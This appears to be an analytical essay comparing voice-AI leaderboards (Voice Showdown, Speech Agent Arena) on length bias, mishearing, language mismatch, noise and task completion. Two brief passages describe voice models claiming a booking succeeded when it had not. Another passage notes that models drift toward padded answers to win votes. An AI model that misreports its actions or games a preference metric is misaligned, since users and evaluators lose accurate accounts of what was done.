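
The tables below show the scores after style control. The ranks come from applying Scale's usual rule to the adjusted intervals. The last column compares each model's change with the average change on its list.

**Dictate**

| Model | Adjusted score | 95% interval | Rank before → after | Change | Change relative to average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 1044 | 1028–1058 | 1 → 1 | −29 | −42 |
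| Gemini 3 Flash | 1043 | 1028–1055 | 1 → 1 | −25 | −38 |
| GPT-4o Audio | 1015 | 1004–1027 | 3 → 3 | −4 | −17 |
| Qwen 3 Omni | 1000 | 980–1015 | 3 → 3 | 0 | −13 |
| Gemma 3n | 943 | 925–962 | 5 → 5 | +25 | +12 |
| Voxtral Small | 941 | 916–961 | 5 → 5 | +16 | +3 |
| GPT Realtime | 926 | 915–938 | 7 → 5 | +51 | +38 |
| Phi-4 Multimodal | 797 | 770–825 | 8 → 8 | +68 | +55 |

**Speech-to-speech**

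| Model | Adjusted score | 95% interval | Rank before → after | Change | Change relative to average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o Audio | 1102 | 1091–1115 | 1 → 1 | +43 | +4 |
| Grok Voice | 1093 | 1080–1111 | 3 → 1 | +69 | +30 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Audio | 1075 | 1060–1089 | 1 → 2 | +15 | −24 |
| GPT Realtime | 1015 | 1004–1025 | 5 → 4 | +53 | +14 |
| Qwen 3 Omni | 1000 | 982–1021 | 3 → 4 | 0 | −39 |
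| GPT Realtime 1.5 | 973 | 958–984 | 6 → 5 | +53 | +14 |

The correction narrows the gap between the first and last Dictate models from 344 points to 247 but barely changes the ranks. Only GPT Realtime moves, from seventh to a tie for fifth, and most of its gain comes from formatting. Its plain writing is unsurprising for a model built for conversation. In the text arena, OpenAI's o3, which often sent answers without formatting codes, similarly rose from ninth to fifth when Scale AI controlled for formatting alone.

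The top of the S2S list changes more. Gosai and colleagues describe Grok Voice as "a close #2", but under Scale's rule it shares first place with GPT-4o Audio. Gemini 2.5 Flash Audio drops to second because its interval ends at 1089, just below the 1091 where GPT-4o Audio's starts. Grok's expected win rate against Qwen 3 Omni was 53% before the correction. The adjusted scores imply that it would be 63% if both models gave answers of the same length and formatting.

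The correction should hurt some models and help others, but no S2S model loses points because Scale fixes Qwen 3 Omni's score at 1000. Qwen gives long answers, so the correction lowers its estimated strength, and the other models' scores rise instead of Qwen's falling. Gemini 2.5 Flash Audio is closest to Qwen in answer length, so it gains the least. Both models fall relative to the average model.

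Dictate scores are anchored to Qwen, so the small change in GPT-4o Audio's score after the correction only shows that style helps it about as much as it helps Qwen. Compared with the average Dictate model, GPT-4o Audio loses 17 points. This undermines the conclusion of Gosai and colleagues, who call GPT-4o Audio "the cleanest signal in the leaderboard" because its score barely moves, and infer that its content accounts for almost all of its ranking.

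The technical report's text and tables differ slightly here too. In the text, the Gemini models lose 25 and 21 points and GPT Realtime gains 55. A slight shift in Qwen's estimated strength would explain the difference. The tables are the better source because they include the intervals.

Style control can have much larger effects. In the text arena in November 2025, it moved Gemini 2.5 Pro from a tie for first to 12th, according to Scale AI. Scores near the top of that list were closer together, so a similar loss of points could move a model down more places.

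### Padding or a fuller answer

Whether the adjusted ranking is better depends on why people choose longer answers. Suppose the man baking a cake voted for the list of four egg substitutes over a single suggestion, mashed banana. The correction removes a bias if he chose the list because it sounded thorough. But if he chose it because his guest hates bananas, the extra options were useful, and the correction takes away credit the model deserved.

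The regression can't distinguish these cases, because it includes an answer's length but not its usefulness. When LMSYS introduced the method, it warned that length might be correlated with quality. Explaining each step of a solution, for instance, could make an answer both longer and more accurate. Scale AI also accepts that its style controls may miss other influences on the vote.

There is good evidence that voters prefer longer responses partly for their substance. When Talk Arena's voters explained their choices to Li and colleagues, for example, they mentioned the level of detail more often than any other reason.

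Huang and colleagues found similar evidence. One of their models, whose median answer was only 61 tokens long, came last of ten even after style control. The AI agent that had trained it then received the votes and trained it further. The new version's median answer was 508 tokens long, and its adjusted score rose from 207 points behind a fixed reference model to 35 points behind. If voters had cared only about length, and the correction had fully removed that effect, the adjusted score should have risen much less. But the extra training may also have improved the model in other ways, and another model gained 98 points without writing longer answers.

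The same study supports a correction, because five of the ten models wrote longer answers after the agents received the votes. Developers who follow a leaderboard have the same incentive, and padding answers is much easier than improving them. Without style control, a developer could move up the leaderboard by making every answer longer.

Zilinskas and colleagues compared the raw and adjusted rankings with seven benchmarks of ability. Controlling for formatting slightly lowered the correlation with all seven, though none of the differences was statistically clear. On the broadest benchmark, the correlation was 0.72 for the raw ranking and 0.70 for the adjusted one. So there is no evidence that the adjusted ranking is a better measure of ability. Even if there were, many people who use voice models want good conversation more than high test scores.

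Zilinskas and colleagues recommend publishing both rankings side by side, and Scale lets readers switch between them. That seems right, but Gosai and colleagues go further when they write that Grok Voice's baseline rank "undersells its actual performance quality". This assumes that the length of an answer isn't part of its quality. The data show only that Grok would probably rank higher if voters ignored length.

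The baseline ranking is more useful to someone who plans to use a model without changing how it answers. The adjusted ranking may help a developer who plans to set the length and format of answers, though a model told to write more won't necessarily add anything useful.

A better test would vary the length of an answer without changing its substance. Scale could have a model give the same advice in a short and a padded version, then show each to a random half of users alongside the same rival answer. If the padded version won more often, that would be evidence of a bias towards longer answers. LMSYS said in 2024 that it hoped to run randomised trials of this kind.

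### Counting tokens in speech

A response takes longer to hear than to read. A hundred extra tokens are about 75 words, or half a minute of listening, and a listener can't skim them or skip to the useful part as a reader can.

In *Speechworthy Instruction-tuned Language Models*, Cho, Jedema and colleagues (2024) had people rate GPT-4's answers to 80 questions, presented either as text or read aloud by a synthetic voice. The helpfulness score was 1.95 out of 2 in both formats. The score for length fell from 1.70 for text to 1.44 for speech, mostly because listeners found the answers too long.

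But people may complain that an answer is too long and still prefer it to a shorter one. In *Same Words, Different Judgments*, Broukhim, Weibel and Jolly (2026) gave 94 people pairs of answers to 100 prompts. One group read the answers and the other heard them. Both groups rated longer answers higher, but the effect was about 40% larger for readers. Readers and listeners agreed on the better answer for only 53 of the 100 prompts, so a style correction that works for text may not suit speech.

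In that experiment, even the listeners had read the earlier part of each conversation. In two small follow-up tests, listeners heard it instead, and length had almost no effect on their ratings. S2S users also hear the earlier part of the conversation, so their preference for longer answers is somewhat surprising.

Voters might favor longer answers because they can see the transcripts. They can tell at a glance which answer is longer, and need to listen to only three seconds of each before voting. This lets them reward a long answer without listening to all of it, which someone using a voice assistant while driving cannot do. Scale could test this by hiding the transcripts from some users and comparing the coefficients for length.

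Other tests favor short replies. *EVA-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for voice agents, instructs its judges that spoken replies should typically be two to four sentences long, with an exception for essential details such as confirmation codes. A model tuned to do well on that benchmark could lose votes in Voice Showdown because its replies are short.

The way Scale counts tokens may also be a poor fit for short spoken answers. In its report on the text arena, Scale AI defines the length feature as the plain difference between two token counts. By that measure, answers of 20 and 40 tokens differ as much as answers of 500 and 520, although the second of the short answers takes twice as long to hear. LMSYS avoids this by dividing the difference by the combined length:

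(40 − 20) / (40 + 20) ≈ 0.33

(520 − 500) / (520 + 500) ≈ 0.02

In the French data, one standard deviation of extra length was associated with 45% higher odds of winning among answers of below-average length, compared with 6% among longer answers. If voice users behave similarly, a correction based on the plain difference in tokens will be too small when both answers are short and too large when both are long.

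Seconds of audio would be a more natural measure of length for S2S, because two voices can take different amounts of time to say the same words. Scale could add duration to the regression alongside the token count. If users liked extra words but disliked extra listening time, the two coefficients would have opposite signs.

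## Why models lose: hearing, content and speech

Style control estimates what voters like from their votes, but S2S voters can also give their reasons. After choosing a winner, they can tick any of three complaints about the loser: it misheard them, its answer was insufficient, or it sounded worse. Voters in both modes can also write a comment. This feedback doesn't affect the scores, so a loss counts the same whether the model misunderstood the question or had a less pleasant voice.

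Models lose for different reasons. Gosai and colleagues attribute 51% of GPT Realtime 1.5's failures to mishearing. Gemini 2.5 Flash Audio and Qwen 3 Omni lose mainly because of how they sound. Grok Voice's failures are spread evenly across hearing, content and speech.

Some of the comments describe models mishearing users and giving badly wrong answers. One user mentioned an interview with a company called Quest Management and got information about risk management. When another spoke a Nigerian language, GPT Realtime 1.5 took it for incoherent speech and recommended mental health assistance, while Qwen 3 Omni recognised the language as Nigerian. Scale chose these comments as illustrations, so they may not be typical.

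Voters know what they said, so they can notice mishearing more easily than they can explain a poor answer. If a model misses one detail of a long request, its reply may just seem incomplete, and the voter may blame the content. *SpeechGym* (2026) compared the same tasks in speech and text, and found that agents got a detail wrong through mishearing in 32% of spoken runs, against 2% of text runs. These mistakes led to failed attempts to use software tools.

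Even trained reviewers can struggle to tell why a voice agent failed. Two raters reviewed 90 failed calls for *τ-Elicitation* (2026), a test in which voice agents collect details from callers. They blamed the agent for 81 of them, but could settle the type of failure in only 66, even after discussion. Scale's voters usually have less time and no record of what the model heard.

Ties probably hide some failures too. If both models mishear a question and the user votes "both bad", neither model loses, so the complaint form presumably records nothing.

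### A share of losses is not an error rate

GPT Realtime 1.5's 51% doesn't mean that it mishears half of what people say. Suppose two invented models, Alder and Birch, each take part in 100 comparisons, and voters tick one complaint for each loss:

| | Alder | Birch |
|---|---|---|
| Losses | 30 | 60 |
| Losses blamed on mishearing | 15 | 20 |
| Share of losses blamed on mishearing | 50% | 33% |
| Losses to mishearing per 100 comparisons | 15 | 20 |

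Mishearing accounts for a larger share of Alder's losses than of Birch's, but Birch loses more often because of mishearing. If Alder's developer improved only Alder's voice, Alder would lose less often, and the share of its losses blamed on mishearing would rise.

GPT Realtime 1.5's scores imply that it loses about 64% of its comparisons, or 54% if a fifth of comparisons are ties. If the 51% applies to all of those losses, the model loses between 28% and 33% of its comparisons at least partly because it misheard. That share is high, but it isn't an error rate, because it leaves out questions the model misheard without losing, and voters may have attributed other faults to mishearing.

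The complaint about speech is harder to interpret because "sounded worse" is a comparison, and a good voice can sound worse than an excellent one. Gemini 2.5 Flash Audio tied for first place in S2S, so speech may account for most of its losses because it has few other weaknesses.

*RW-Voice-EQ Bench* (Ayllon, Baird and colleagues, 2026) provides some independent support for this. Paid listeners rated 15 speech-to-speech systems in difficult situations, such as a bad phone line or a hostile caller. A native-audio version of Gemini 2.5 Flash came third for how natural its voice sounded and first for staying useful under those conditions. GPT Realtime 2, a successor to the OpenAI models in the arena, did well on four of the five measures but missed the top five for naturalness. Hume AI, which ran the study, sells voice evaluations.

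Gu and colleagues report that each model's best voices tend to lose on hearing and content rather than on speech, and infer that hearing and content decide the result once a voice sounds good enough. But a voice that people like will by definition lose few comparisons on speech, so by the same arithmetic the other complaints must make up a larger share of its losses.

### Which models do best in which languages

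In Dictate, the two Gemini 3 models lead in every language, and their advantage grows outside English. No S2S model leads in every language. GPT-4o Audio leads in most languages other than English, including Arabic and Turkish, but Gemini 2.5 Flash Audio does best in French, and Grok Voice is competitive in Japanese and Portuguese. Some of these results may be based on few votes.

GPT Realtime 1.5 wins less than half of its comparisons in every language except English. This sounds like a weakness in foreign languages, but the model's overall win rate is only about 36%. With 65% of comparisons in English, it could win half of those only if it won 10% of the others:

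0.65 × 0.50 + 0.35 × 0.10 = 0.36

It therefore probably loses more often than it wins in English as well.

Language mismatch is better evidence of a multilingual problem. Gosai and colleagues measured how often models answered in English when the prompt was in another language:

| Model | English replies to non-English prompts |
|---|---|
| GPT Realtime 1.5 | about 20% |
| GPT Realtime | about 10% |
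| GPT-4o Audio | about 7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Audio | about 7% |

Grok Voice was the most stable. The launch announcement differs slightly from the technical report, giving roughly 20% for "GPT Realtime models" as a group. The report's figures are more specific, and VentureBeat also gives 20% for the newer model and about half that for the older one.

The mismatches often occurred in widely spoken languages that the models officially support, including Hindi, Spanish, Arabic and Turkish. One user asked in Portuguese to practise Portuguese and got a reply in English. Some English replies may have been appropriate, as when a user wanted a translation, but such requests are unlikely to explain why one model's rate is nearly three times another's.

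Answering in English when the prompt is in another language explains only part of GPT Realtime 1.5's trouble with hearing. If 35% of its prompts are not in English and it answers a fifth of those in English, this mistake affects 7% of its comparisons. Even if the model lost all of them and every voter blamed mishearing, they would account for about a quarter of its losses to mishearing. The rest must come from replies in the right language, or from the reverse mistake of answering English speakers in another language, which Scale also observed.

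In its developer forum announcement, *gpt-realtime-1.5 is live in Realtime API*, OpenAI reported a 10.23% gain in transcribing letters and digits. It also described the new model's multilingual handling as "more reliable" but gave no figure. The model may well transcribe a clearly spoken booking code better and still do worse on a casual question asked in a noisy kitchen.

Other models have similar problems. *Can Omni-modal LLMs Understand Spoken Intentions?* (2026) found that several small models, including Qwen2.5-Omni, often fail to reply in Chinese to Chinese requests. *τ-Multilingual* (Ray, dos Santos Paiva and colleagues, 2026) found that newer GPT, Gemini and Grok voice models handling customer-service calls completed nearly as many tasks in Spanish, Portuguese and Hindi as in English, but fewer in Korean and Mandarin.

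### Why short prompts cause trouble

Mishearing is the most common complaint on prompts under 10 seconds, at 38%. On prompts over 40 seconds, the most common complaint is about content, at 31%. Gu and colleagues explain that short recordings give a model less information, while long requests are easier to understand but harder to answer well.

The largest share, 31%, is odd because if the three complaints covered every loss, at least one would account for a third or more. Scale may separately count losses for which voters ticked no complaint or several. If so, each complaint would account for a larger share of the losses for which voters ticked only one.

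Short prompts also make language mismatch more likely, because a model identifies a language by its characteristic sounds and words, and a short recording contains few of them. Some words don't identify the language, such as "ja", which exists in more than ten languages according to *Are you speaking my languages?*, a Google DeepMind study by Kim, Joshi and colleagues (2026). A cough or a passing car can also obscure a large part of a short sentence.

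Studies of speech recognition show a similar pattern. In *Vimarsha* (2026), a test of recognisers for Indian languages, the best systems made many more errors on recordings under four seconds, and their error rates levelled off beyond eight seconds. Microsoft's Azure recogniser, by contrast, made more errors on longer recordings. *Factors affecting ASR performance* (2026) also found more errors on very short recordings in Indian languages, partly because the start and end of a recording are hard to process. Scale's five-second minimum therefore still lets through many difficult prompts.

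When a recording is ambiguous, a model may rely more on context. Kim and colleagues tested this with a transcription model based on Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite and recordings of single English words. Characters not used in English appeared in 1.7% of the transcripts when the instruction named the correct language and in 22.5% when it named a wrong one. A more cautious instruction, which said the recording might contain the named language and others, reduced the share to 2.0%.

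Earlier turns of a conversation could mislead a voice model in the same way. If someone has been speaking Spanish and switches to English for a short question, the earlier Spanish is a wrong hint about the language of the question. Gosai and colleagues saw models carry a language over like this. Their error rates can't be compared with those of Kim and colleagues, who accepted the Latin alphabet in every language and so would not have counted an English transcript of a Hindi question as an error.

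Developers can avoid some mismatches by restricting the model to one language. OpenAI's *Realtime Prompting Guide* recommends this to prevent accidental switching in noisy or multilingual settings. A bank that serves only Spanish speakers can easily do this, so the 20% figure may overstate the risk for its customers. Mismatches are harder to avoid in an assistant for people who switch languages. In *Realtime API Language Switching*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, one developer says they detected the language at every turn, but the detection was sometimes wrong, so they added a checkbox that let users turn switching off.

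### Why the same models do better in writing

Qwen 3 Omni, GPT Realtime and GPT-4o Audio, the three models on both leaderboards, answer in the wrong language far less often in Dictate than in S2S. They receive speech in both modes, so mishearing alone should produce similar rates. Gosai and colleagues conclude that the companies included too few languages in post-training for speech, the later stage of training that shapes how a model responds.

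That is an inference, since Scale didn't inspect the companies' training data. The two modes may also have different users and prompts. If S2S users speak more briefly, or from noisier places, S2S models will make more mistakes for that reason alone. A fairer test would send the same recordings to each model twice, once for a written answer and once for a spoken one.

Tan, Tao and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the Output-Mode Gap in Speech Language Models...*, ran such a test on two other models, using spoken maths questions. Both models can write text alone or alternate between pieces of text and pieces of audio. The researchers scored the text in both cases, so an unclear voice could not affect the result:

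| Model | Correct when producing text only | Correct when also producing speech |
|---|---|---|
| Step-Audio-2-mini | 75% | 32% |
| Baichuan-Audio | 66% | 54% |

When these models speak, the audio they have just generated becomes part of the context they use to predict the next words. Speaking can therefore make the content of the answer worse, even when the model has heard the same question.

The researchers then trained Step-Audio-2-mini to imitate its own text-only answers while speaking, which reduced its gap from 43 percentage points to 16. This supports Scale's view that training could help, but the test measured mathematical accuracy, not the choice of language. The same explanation may also not apply to Qwen 3 Omni, which works differently, with one part of the model writing the answer and another speaking it.

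A gap exists in English too. *Audio MultiChallenge* (Gosai, Vuong and colleagues, 2025) found that models able to answer in both forms passed 19.4% of its English-only tasks when answering in text and 16.8% when they also had to speak. Languages missing from the training data can't explain that difference, so at least part of the weakness in S2S is probably more general.

A model may reply in English even when it has correctly recognized that the user is speaking another language. Text models, which take no audio input, also sometimes answer in the wrong language. *OLA* (2026) describes earlier research in which they did so even when explicitly told to respond in Hindi. Scale could distinguish mishearing from a wrong choice of reply language by checking whether the English replies answer the questions people asked. If GPT Realtime 1.5 correctly answers a Hindi question in English, it understood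 the Hindi, and the problem is its choice of reply language.

### What changes in long conversations

Content accounts for 23% of failures on the first turn and 43% from the eleventh turn on. As a conversation goes on, comparisons depend less on whether a model understood the speaker and more on whether it gave a good answer.

Most models also win less often as conversations get longer, while the two GPT Realtime models win slightly more often. Arena win rates can't support VentureBeat's summary of this result, "Models degrade in conversation", because every comparison awards one win in total, split evenly in a tie. The average win rate, weighted by how often each model appears, is therefore always 50%. If all six models became equally worse after ten turns, none of their win rates would change.

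The shift from hearing to content may partly reflect who stays. People whom a model keeps mishearing are likely to give up or change models. To take an invented example, suppose a model mishears 30 of its 100 users 40% of the time, perhaps because of their accents, and mishears the other 70 only 10% of the time. On the first turn, the average is 19%. If three-quarters of the first group and a quarter of the second leave before turn 11, 60 users remain, and the average falls to about 14%:

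(7.5 × 40% + 52.5 × 10%) / 60 ≈ 14%

The model hears no better than before.

If this effect were strong, the model already in use should have an advantage over its opponent in long conversations, because the remaining users are the ones it understands. Gosai and colleagues found almost no such advantage across all S2S comparisons, over half of which come after the first turn. That is some evidence against a large effect, but an estimate for turn 11 onwards would be a better test.

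Long conversations may be harder because the model has more to remember. *Audio MultiChallenge* tested this with conversations of three to eight turns, giving every model the same history and checking that the earlier replies contained no mistakes. The number of turns made no clear difference, but the total length of the user's speech mattered for some tasks. On tests of whether a model contradicted itself, the average pass rate fell from 33% with under a minute of speech to 20% with three to five minutes. In Voice Showdown, models also have to deal with earlier mistakes, which might make long conversations harder than in this test.

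Poor answers late in a conversation can also result from problems with earlier speech. *Do Multi-Turn Conversational Capabilities Carry Over from Text to Speech?* (2026) adapted 354 of those conversations to ten languages. The researchers, from Nankai University and Alibaba, replaced parts of the users' speech with transcripts that each model had made itself. Meta's Muse-Spark 1.2 showed the largest effect:

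| What Muse-Spark received from the user | Conversations passed |
|---|---|
| Speech throughout | 32% |
| A transcript of the last turn only | 39% |
| Transcripts of all earlier turns, with the last turn as speech | 53% |
| Transcripts throughout | 59% |

Muse-Spark could evidently transcribe the earlier turns well enough to benefit from its own transcripts, but had trouble using the same information directly from the audio. A voter who got a poor answer for this reason would probably call it insufficient. The comparison somewhat favours the earlier turns, since there were several of them and only one last turn. Alibaba's own Qwen3.8 Omni gained nothing from either change, so the problem doesn't affect every model. None of the six main models in the study was on Voice Showdown's launch lists.

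### Background noise

Gosai and colleagues also compared recordings by signal-to-noise ratio, which measures how loud the speech is relative to everything else. Failures blamed on mishearing were about 12% more common in the worst quarter of recordings, which often had background noise, echoes or a distant microphone. GPT Realtime 1.5 was the most sensitive to poor audio, with an effect roughly twice the average, and the leading Gemini models were the least sensitive.

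The report doesn't specify whether 12% is a relative increase or a difference in percentage points. If mishearing caused 30% of losses on clearer recordings, it would cause about 34% on noisy ones under the first reading and 42% under the second. Either figure could understate the effect of noise. Both models receive the same recording and may both mishear it, which would probably lead to a tie rather than a loss.

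The kind of noise also matters. According to *Introducing Real World VoiceEQ* (2026), Hume AI's summary of its own study, speech recognisers made roughly four times as many errors over noise such as traffic or chatter as over music. Grouping all noise into a single category would hide that difference.

Noise can also lead to failures that don't look like mishearing. *τ-Voice* (2026) examined 48 failures on tasks vulnerable to noise and attributed 16 to transcription and 16 to faulty logic. *From Text to Voice* (2026) looked at 254 failures that GPT Realtime 1.5 made when requests to use software tools were spoken instead of typed. In 54% of them, the model chose the right action but got a detail wrong, as it might after mishearing a name or number. In another 37%, it made the wrong decision about whether or how to act. More varied training recordings, which Scale recommends, might reduce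 the errors of detail without doing much about the wrong decisions.

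## What live-call tests show about the same models

Voice Showdown can't test how a model handles interruptions, because voters send one recording and get two complete answers to it. Suppose the man baking a cake hears a model suggest mashed banana and cuts in with "No, she can't stand bananas." A good voice model would stop talking and offer him something else. But if voters could interrupt, he would have no reason to cut in on a model that suggested yoghurt, so his vote would no longer compare two answers to the same words.

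Comparing single answers leaves out other things that matter on a call. Voters can't reward a model for speed, because Scale holds back both answers until both models are ready. They also can't tell whether a model completes a task. Booking a table, for example, takes several exchanges, and then the model has to use a tool, meaning outside software such as the restaurant's booking system. A model may say it has booked the table when it hasn't.

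### Scale's plan for a full-duplex mode

When Scale launched Voice Showdown in March 2026, Gu and colleagues wrote that full-duplex evaluation was "coming to Showdown next", and VentureBeat described it as a third mode in development. By early December, Scale did not appear to have released the mode, published the new ranking method it would need, or published a later analysis of the voice rankings.

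Gu and colleagues complained that existing full-duplex tests used scripted scenarios and automated metrics, and that none used human preference. Most such tests break conversation down into separate skills. Artificial Analysis' *Speech to Speech Benchmarking Methodology* describes four, which the company tests with parts of an academic benchmark called Full-Duplex-Bench:

- staying quiet while the user pauses mid-sentence
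- replying once the user has finished
- dealing with an interruption
- carrying on when the user only says "mm-hmm"

Researchers have since produced many more tests of this kind. *InteractionBench* (2026), which tests timing in voice systems, cites at least eight benchmarks for full-duplex conversation or interruptions. Some use human judgement indirectly. For example, according to *τ-Voice*, Talking Turns scores turn-taking with a model trained on people's judgements. Talking Turns found that voice models interrupt at the wrong moments and rarely make sounds like "mm-hmm".

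### Voting on whole calls

In August 2026, Artificial Analysis opened an arena based on human votes. According to *Announcing the Speech Agent Arena* (2026), paid participants make separate live calls to two anonymous models, then choose the one they preferred. Both calls follow the same scenario, one of 35.

In an example from Artificial Analysis' *Speech Agent Arena Overview*, the participant plays Joanne Mitchell, a new patient who wants a dental check-up on Tuesday at 9:30. If that time is taken, she has to take the earliest free morning and ask the receptionist to read the booking back. The model plays Alex, the receptionist. It can look up her record, check the diary and book a slot, with instructions to keep its replies short.

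Fifteen scenarios, including this one, require the model to use tools. In the other 20, it only has to answer questions, such as what a swimming pool's Sunday hours are. For calls that require tools, AI judges separately work out a task success rate. They first exclude calls in which the participant abandoned or changed the task, then check whether the model took the right final action with the right details. A failed attempt followed by a correct one can count as a success.

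| | Voice Showdown (S2S) | Speech Agent Arena |
|---|---|---|
| What people compare | One answer from each model | One live call with each model |
| What stays the same | The recorded prompt and earlier conversation | The scenario |
| Who votes | ChatLab users, unpaid | Screened participants, paid |
| Whose task | The user's own | One of 35 assigned tasks |
| Language | More than 60 | English in the published example |
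| Options | Either answer, both good or both bad | Either call |
| Response speed | Equalised | Each model's own |
| Completed tasks | Not measured | Scored separately |
| Model fixed at 1000 | Qwen 3 Omni | GPT Realtime 1.5 |
| Systems | Audio-native models | Audio-native models and cascaded systems |

Speech Agent Arena partly avoids the problem of interruptions by comparing calls instead of answers. The caller can interrupt either model, and the two conversations can go in different directions.

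This makes each vote harder to interpret. By the second call, the participant has practised the request, so the call may go more smoothly whichever model answers. A vote for the whole call also doesn't show how well the model handled interruptions, and some callers may never interrupt. Votes also take longer to collect, probably about five minutes of talking each, since the four sample recordings of the dental booking last between two and just over three minutes each.

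The participants also have less at stake than Voice Showdown's users. Someone pretending to need a dentist isn't affected if the appointment was never booked.

### Preference and completed tasks

When the arena launched, Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash Live, set to minimal reasoning, led the preference ranking with 1046 points but completed only 74.6% of its tasks. Grok Voice Think Fast 2.0 had the highest task success rate, at 94.7%, but Artificial Analysis gave it a preference score of 908. With a 138-point lead, Gemini should win about 69% of its comparisons with Grok.

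One reason is that callers hear what the model says but can't see the booking system. Artificial Analysis found that some calls sounded successful even though the final tool call had failed. The two measures also cover different calls, since the overall preference score includes the 20 scenarios that need no tools.

By November, newer models had narrowed the trade-off. These are selected results from Artificial Analysis' *Speech to Speech AI Model & Provider Leaderboard*:

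| Model | Preference score | Task success | Seconds to first audio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Live, minimal reasoning | 1089 | 74.6% | 0.96 |
| Gemini 3.8 Live | 1074 | 93.2% | 1.18 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Live, high reasoning | 1062 | 71.8% | 2.99 |
| Grok Voice 3.0 | 1059 | 94.8% | 0.81 |
| GPT-Live-1 with Sol | 1037 | 90.9% | 1.24 |
| GPT Realtime 1.5 | 1000 | 85.1% | 0.81 |
| Grok Voice 2.0 | 991 | 94.6% | 0.70 |
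| GPT Realtime | 967 | 89.4% | 0.98 |
| GPT-Realtime-2, high reasoning | 920 | 89.8% | 1.14 |

Gemini 3.1 Flash Live still leads Grok Voice 3.0 on preference, but by only 30 points, which implies a win rate of 54%. Grok completes far more tasks, so it would be the better choice for taking real bookings.

Every model listed on both the launch board and the November board has gained points except GPT Realtime 1.5, which is fixed at 1000. The other models' scores rise when GPT Realtime 1.5 does worse against them, so their gains don't necessarily mean they all improved.

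Across the 25 models with both figures, preference and task success correlate at only about 0.4. The correlation drops to about 0.3 without one Qwen model that completed 29% of its tasks.

Artificial Analysis also publishes an overall index, which gives equal weight to task success, preference, a set of spoken reasoning questions and τ-Voice's simulated customer-service calls. It puts preference scores on a scale of 0 to 100 by calculating a model's expected win rate against an opponent with 800 points. Gemini 3.1 Flash Live with minimal reasoning has 1089 points, which converts to about 84. But its overall index is 64.2, the fourth lowest of 22, because it does much worse on the other three measures.

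Automated full-duplex tests don't seem to predict preference well either. Among the models with preference scores, Alibaba's Qwen Audio 3.0 Realtime Plus scores highest on Full-Duplex-Bench, at 98.4%, but has the lowest preference score. The most preferred model gets only 72.3% on the same benchmark. This supports Scale's argument for ranking full-duplex conversation by human votes, though callers may have disliked Qwen's voice or answers rather than its timing.

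### Does speed win votes?

Artificial Analysis reports that models that start speaking sooner generally have higher preference scores. The link is weak on the November board, where delay and preference have a correlation of about −0.1 across the same 25 models. The correlation is about −0.4 without Gemini 3.1 Flash Live at high reasoning, which ranks third despite taking three seconds to start speaking.

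Comparing settings of one model tests the effect of delay better than comparing different models, because the voice is probably the same. Gemini 3.1 Flash Live takes two seconds longer at high reasoning than at minimal reasoning and scores 27 points lower, so the high setting should lose about 54% of direct comparisons between the two. A two-second delay may therefore lose a model a few votes, though better answers at high reasoning could be offsetting a larger effect. Artificial Analysis timed the models on its reasoning questions rather than during the calls, so the delays only approximate what callers experienced.

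In Scale's text arena in 2025, by contrast, slower answers tended to do better. Both results could be right, because a caller who hears silence may wonder whether the line is dead. But fast voice models also differ from slow ones in other ways, so speed itself may not have affected the votes.

A model can also act too soon. *Full-Duplex-Bench-v3* (Lin, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested six voice systems on 100 recordings of people asking for things like flights and apartments. The speakers hesitated, restarted sentences and sometimes changed their minds. One asked about flights to Rome on 1 June, then corrected this to Milan on 3 June. Gemini 3.1 Flash Live searched for flights to Rome, starting more than two seconds before the speaker had finished.

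Gemini 3.1 Flash Live was the fastest of the six overall, taking 4.25 seconds on average to give the substance of its answer. But in 22 of the 100 scenarios it didn't speak at all, usually after using the tools.

### Why the GPT Realtime models change places

GPT Realtime 1.5 is 42 points behind its predecessor in Voice Showdown. In Speech Agent Arena, it was 56 points ahead at launch and 33 points ahead in November. The launch lead had a margin of error of 27 points, so it was probably not due to chance. The November lead would be only slightly larger than that margin.

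The sizes of these gaps are not directly comparable, because Voice Showdown allows ties, which bring scores closer together. The change of direction still needs explaining, and most other tests favour the newer model:

| Test | GPT Realtime | GPT Realtime 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Voice Showdown, S2S | 962 | 920 |
| Speech Agent Arena, launch | 944 | 1000 |
| Speech Agent Arena, November | 967 | 1000 |
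| Task success in those calls | 89.4% | 85.1% |
| *Audio MultiChallenge*, spoken answers | 20.4% | 34.7% |
| τ-Voice | 30.4% | 38.8% |
| Full-Duplex-Bench tests | 93.9% | 95.7% |
| Spoken reasoning questions | 83.3% | 81.4% |

The largest difference is in *Audio MultiChallenge*, Scale's own test. Contributors followed a general strategy rather than a script and talked to a model until it made a mistake. An AI judge then graded how other models replied at the same point. The tasks test whether a model remembers details and instructions, avoids contradicting itself and follows spoken corrections.

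Five of the six S2S models have results in this test, and the order is very different from Voice Showdown's. Scale Labs lists Gemini both with and without extra reasoning:

| Model | Voice Showdown, S2S | *Audio MultiChallenge*, spoken answers |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Audio | 1060 | 13.9%, or 21.5% with reasoning |
| GPT-4o Audio | 1059 | 23.2% |
| Qwen 3 Omni | 1000 | 24.3% |
| GPT Realtime | 962 | 20.4% |
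| GPT Realtime 1.5 | 920 | 34.7% |

The two rankings agree on the order of only two or three of the ten pairs, depending on Gemini's setting. Some pairs are too close to order with confidence, but GPT Realtime 1.5 is clearly first in one ranking and last in the other. The judge reads the text that accompanies each spoken answer, so a pleasant voice doesn't raise a model's score.

The rankings match much better for written answers. *Audio MultiChallenge* has results for six Dictate models, and the two rankings put 12 of the 15 pairs in the same order. Gemini 3 Pro comes first in both.

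Lin and colleagues' test also puts GPT Realtime 1.5 ahead of its rivals. (They call it "GPT-Realtime" but link to version 1.5.) It completed 60% of the tasks, compared with 49% for a Gemini 2.5 Flash model and 43% for Grok, although Gemini and Grok both rank above it in Voice Showdown. The test used only 100 recordings, so its lead over Gemini could be due to chance. In 13.5% of cases, GPT Realtime 1.5 started speaking before the user had finished, the lowest rate of the six systems. The older GPT Realtime was not in the test.

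**Language** is probably part of the explanation. About 35% of Voice Showdown's comparisons are in languages other than English, while Lin and colleagues' recordings and *Audio MultiChallenge* are entirely in English. Suppose GPT Realtime 1.5 beats its predecessor 55% of the time in English, as the November board implies for calls. Voice Showdown's scores imply that it wins 44% overall, so it would have to win only about 24% in other languages:

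0.65 × 0.55 + 0.35 × 0.24 ≈ 0.44

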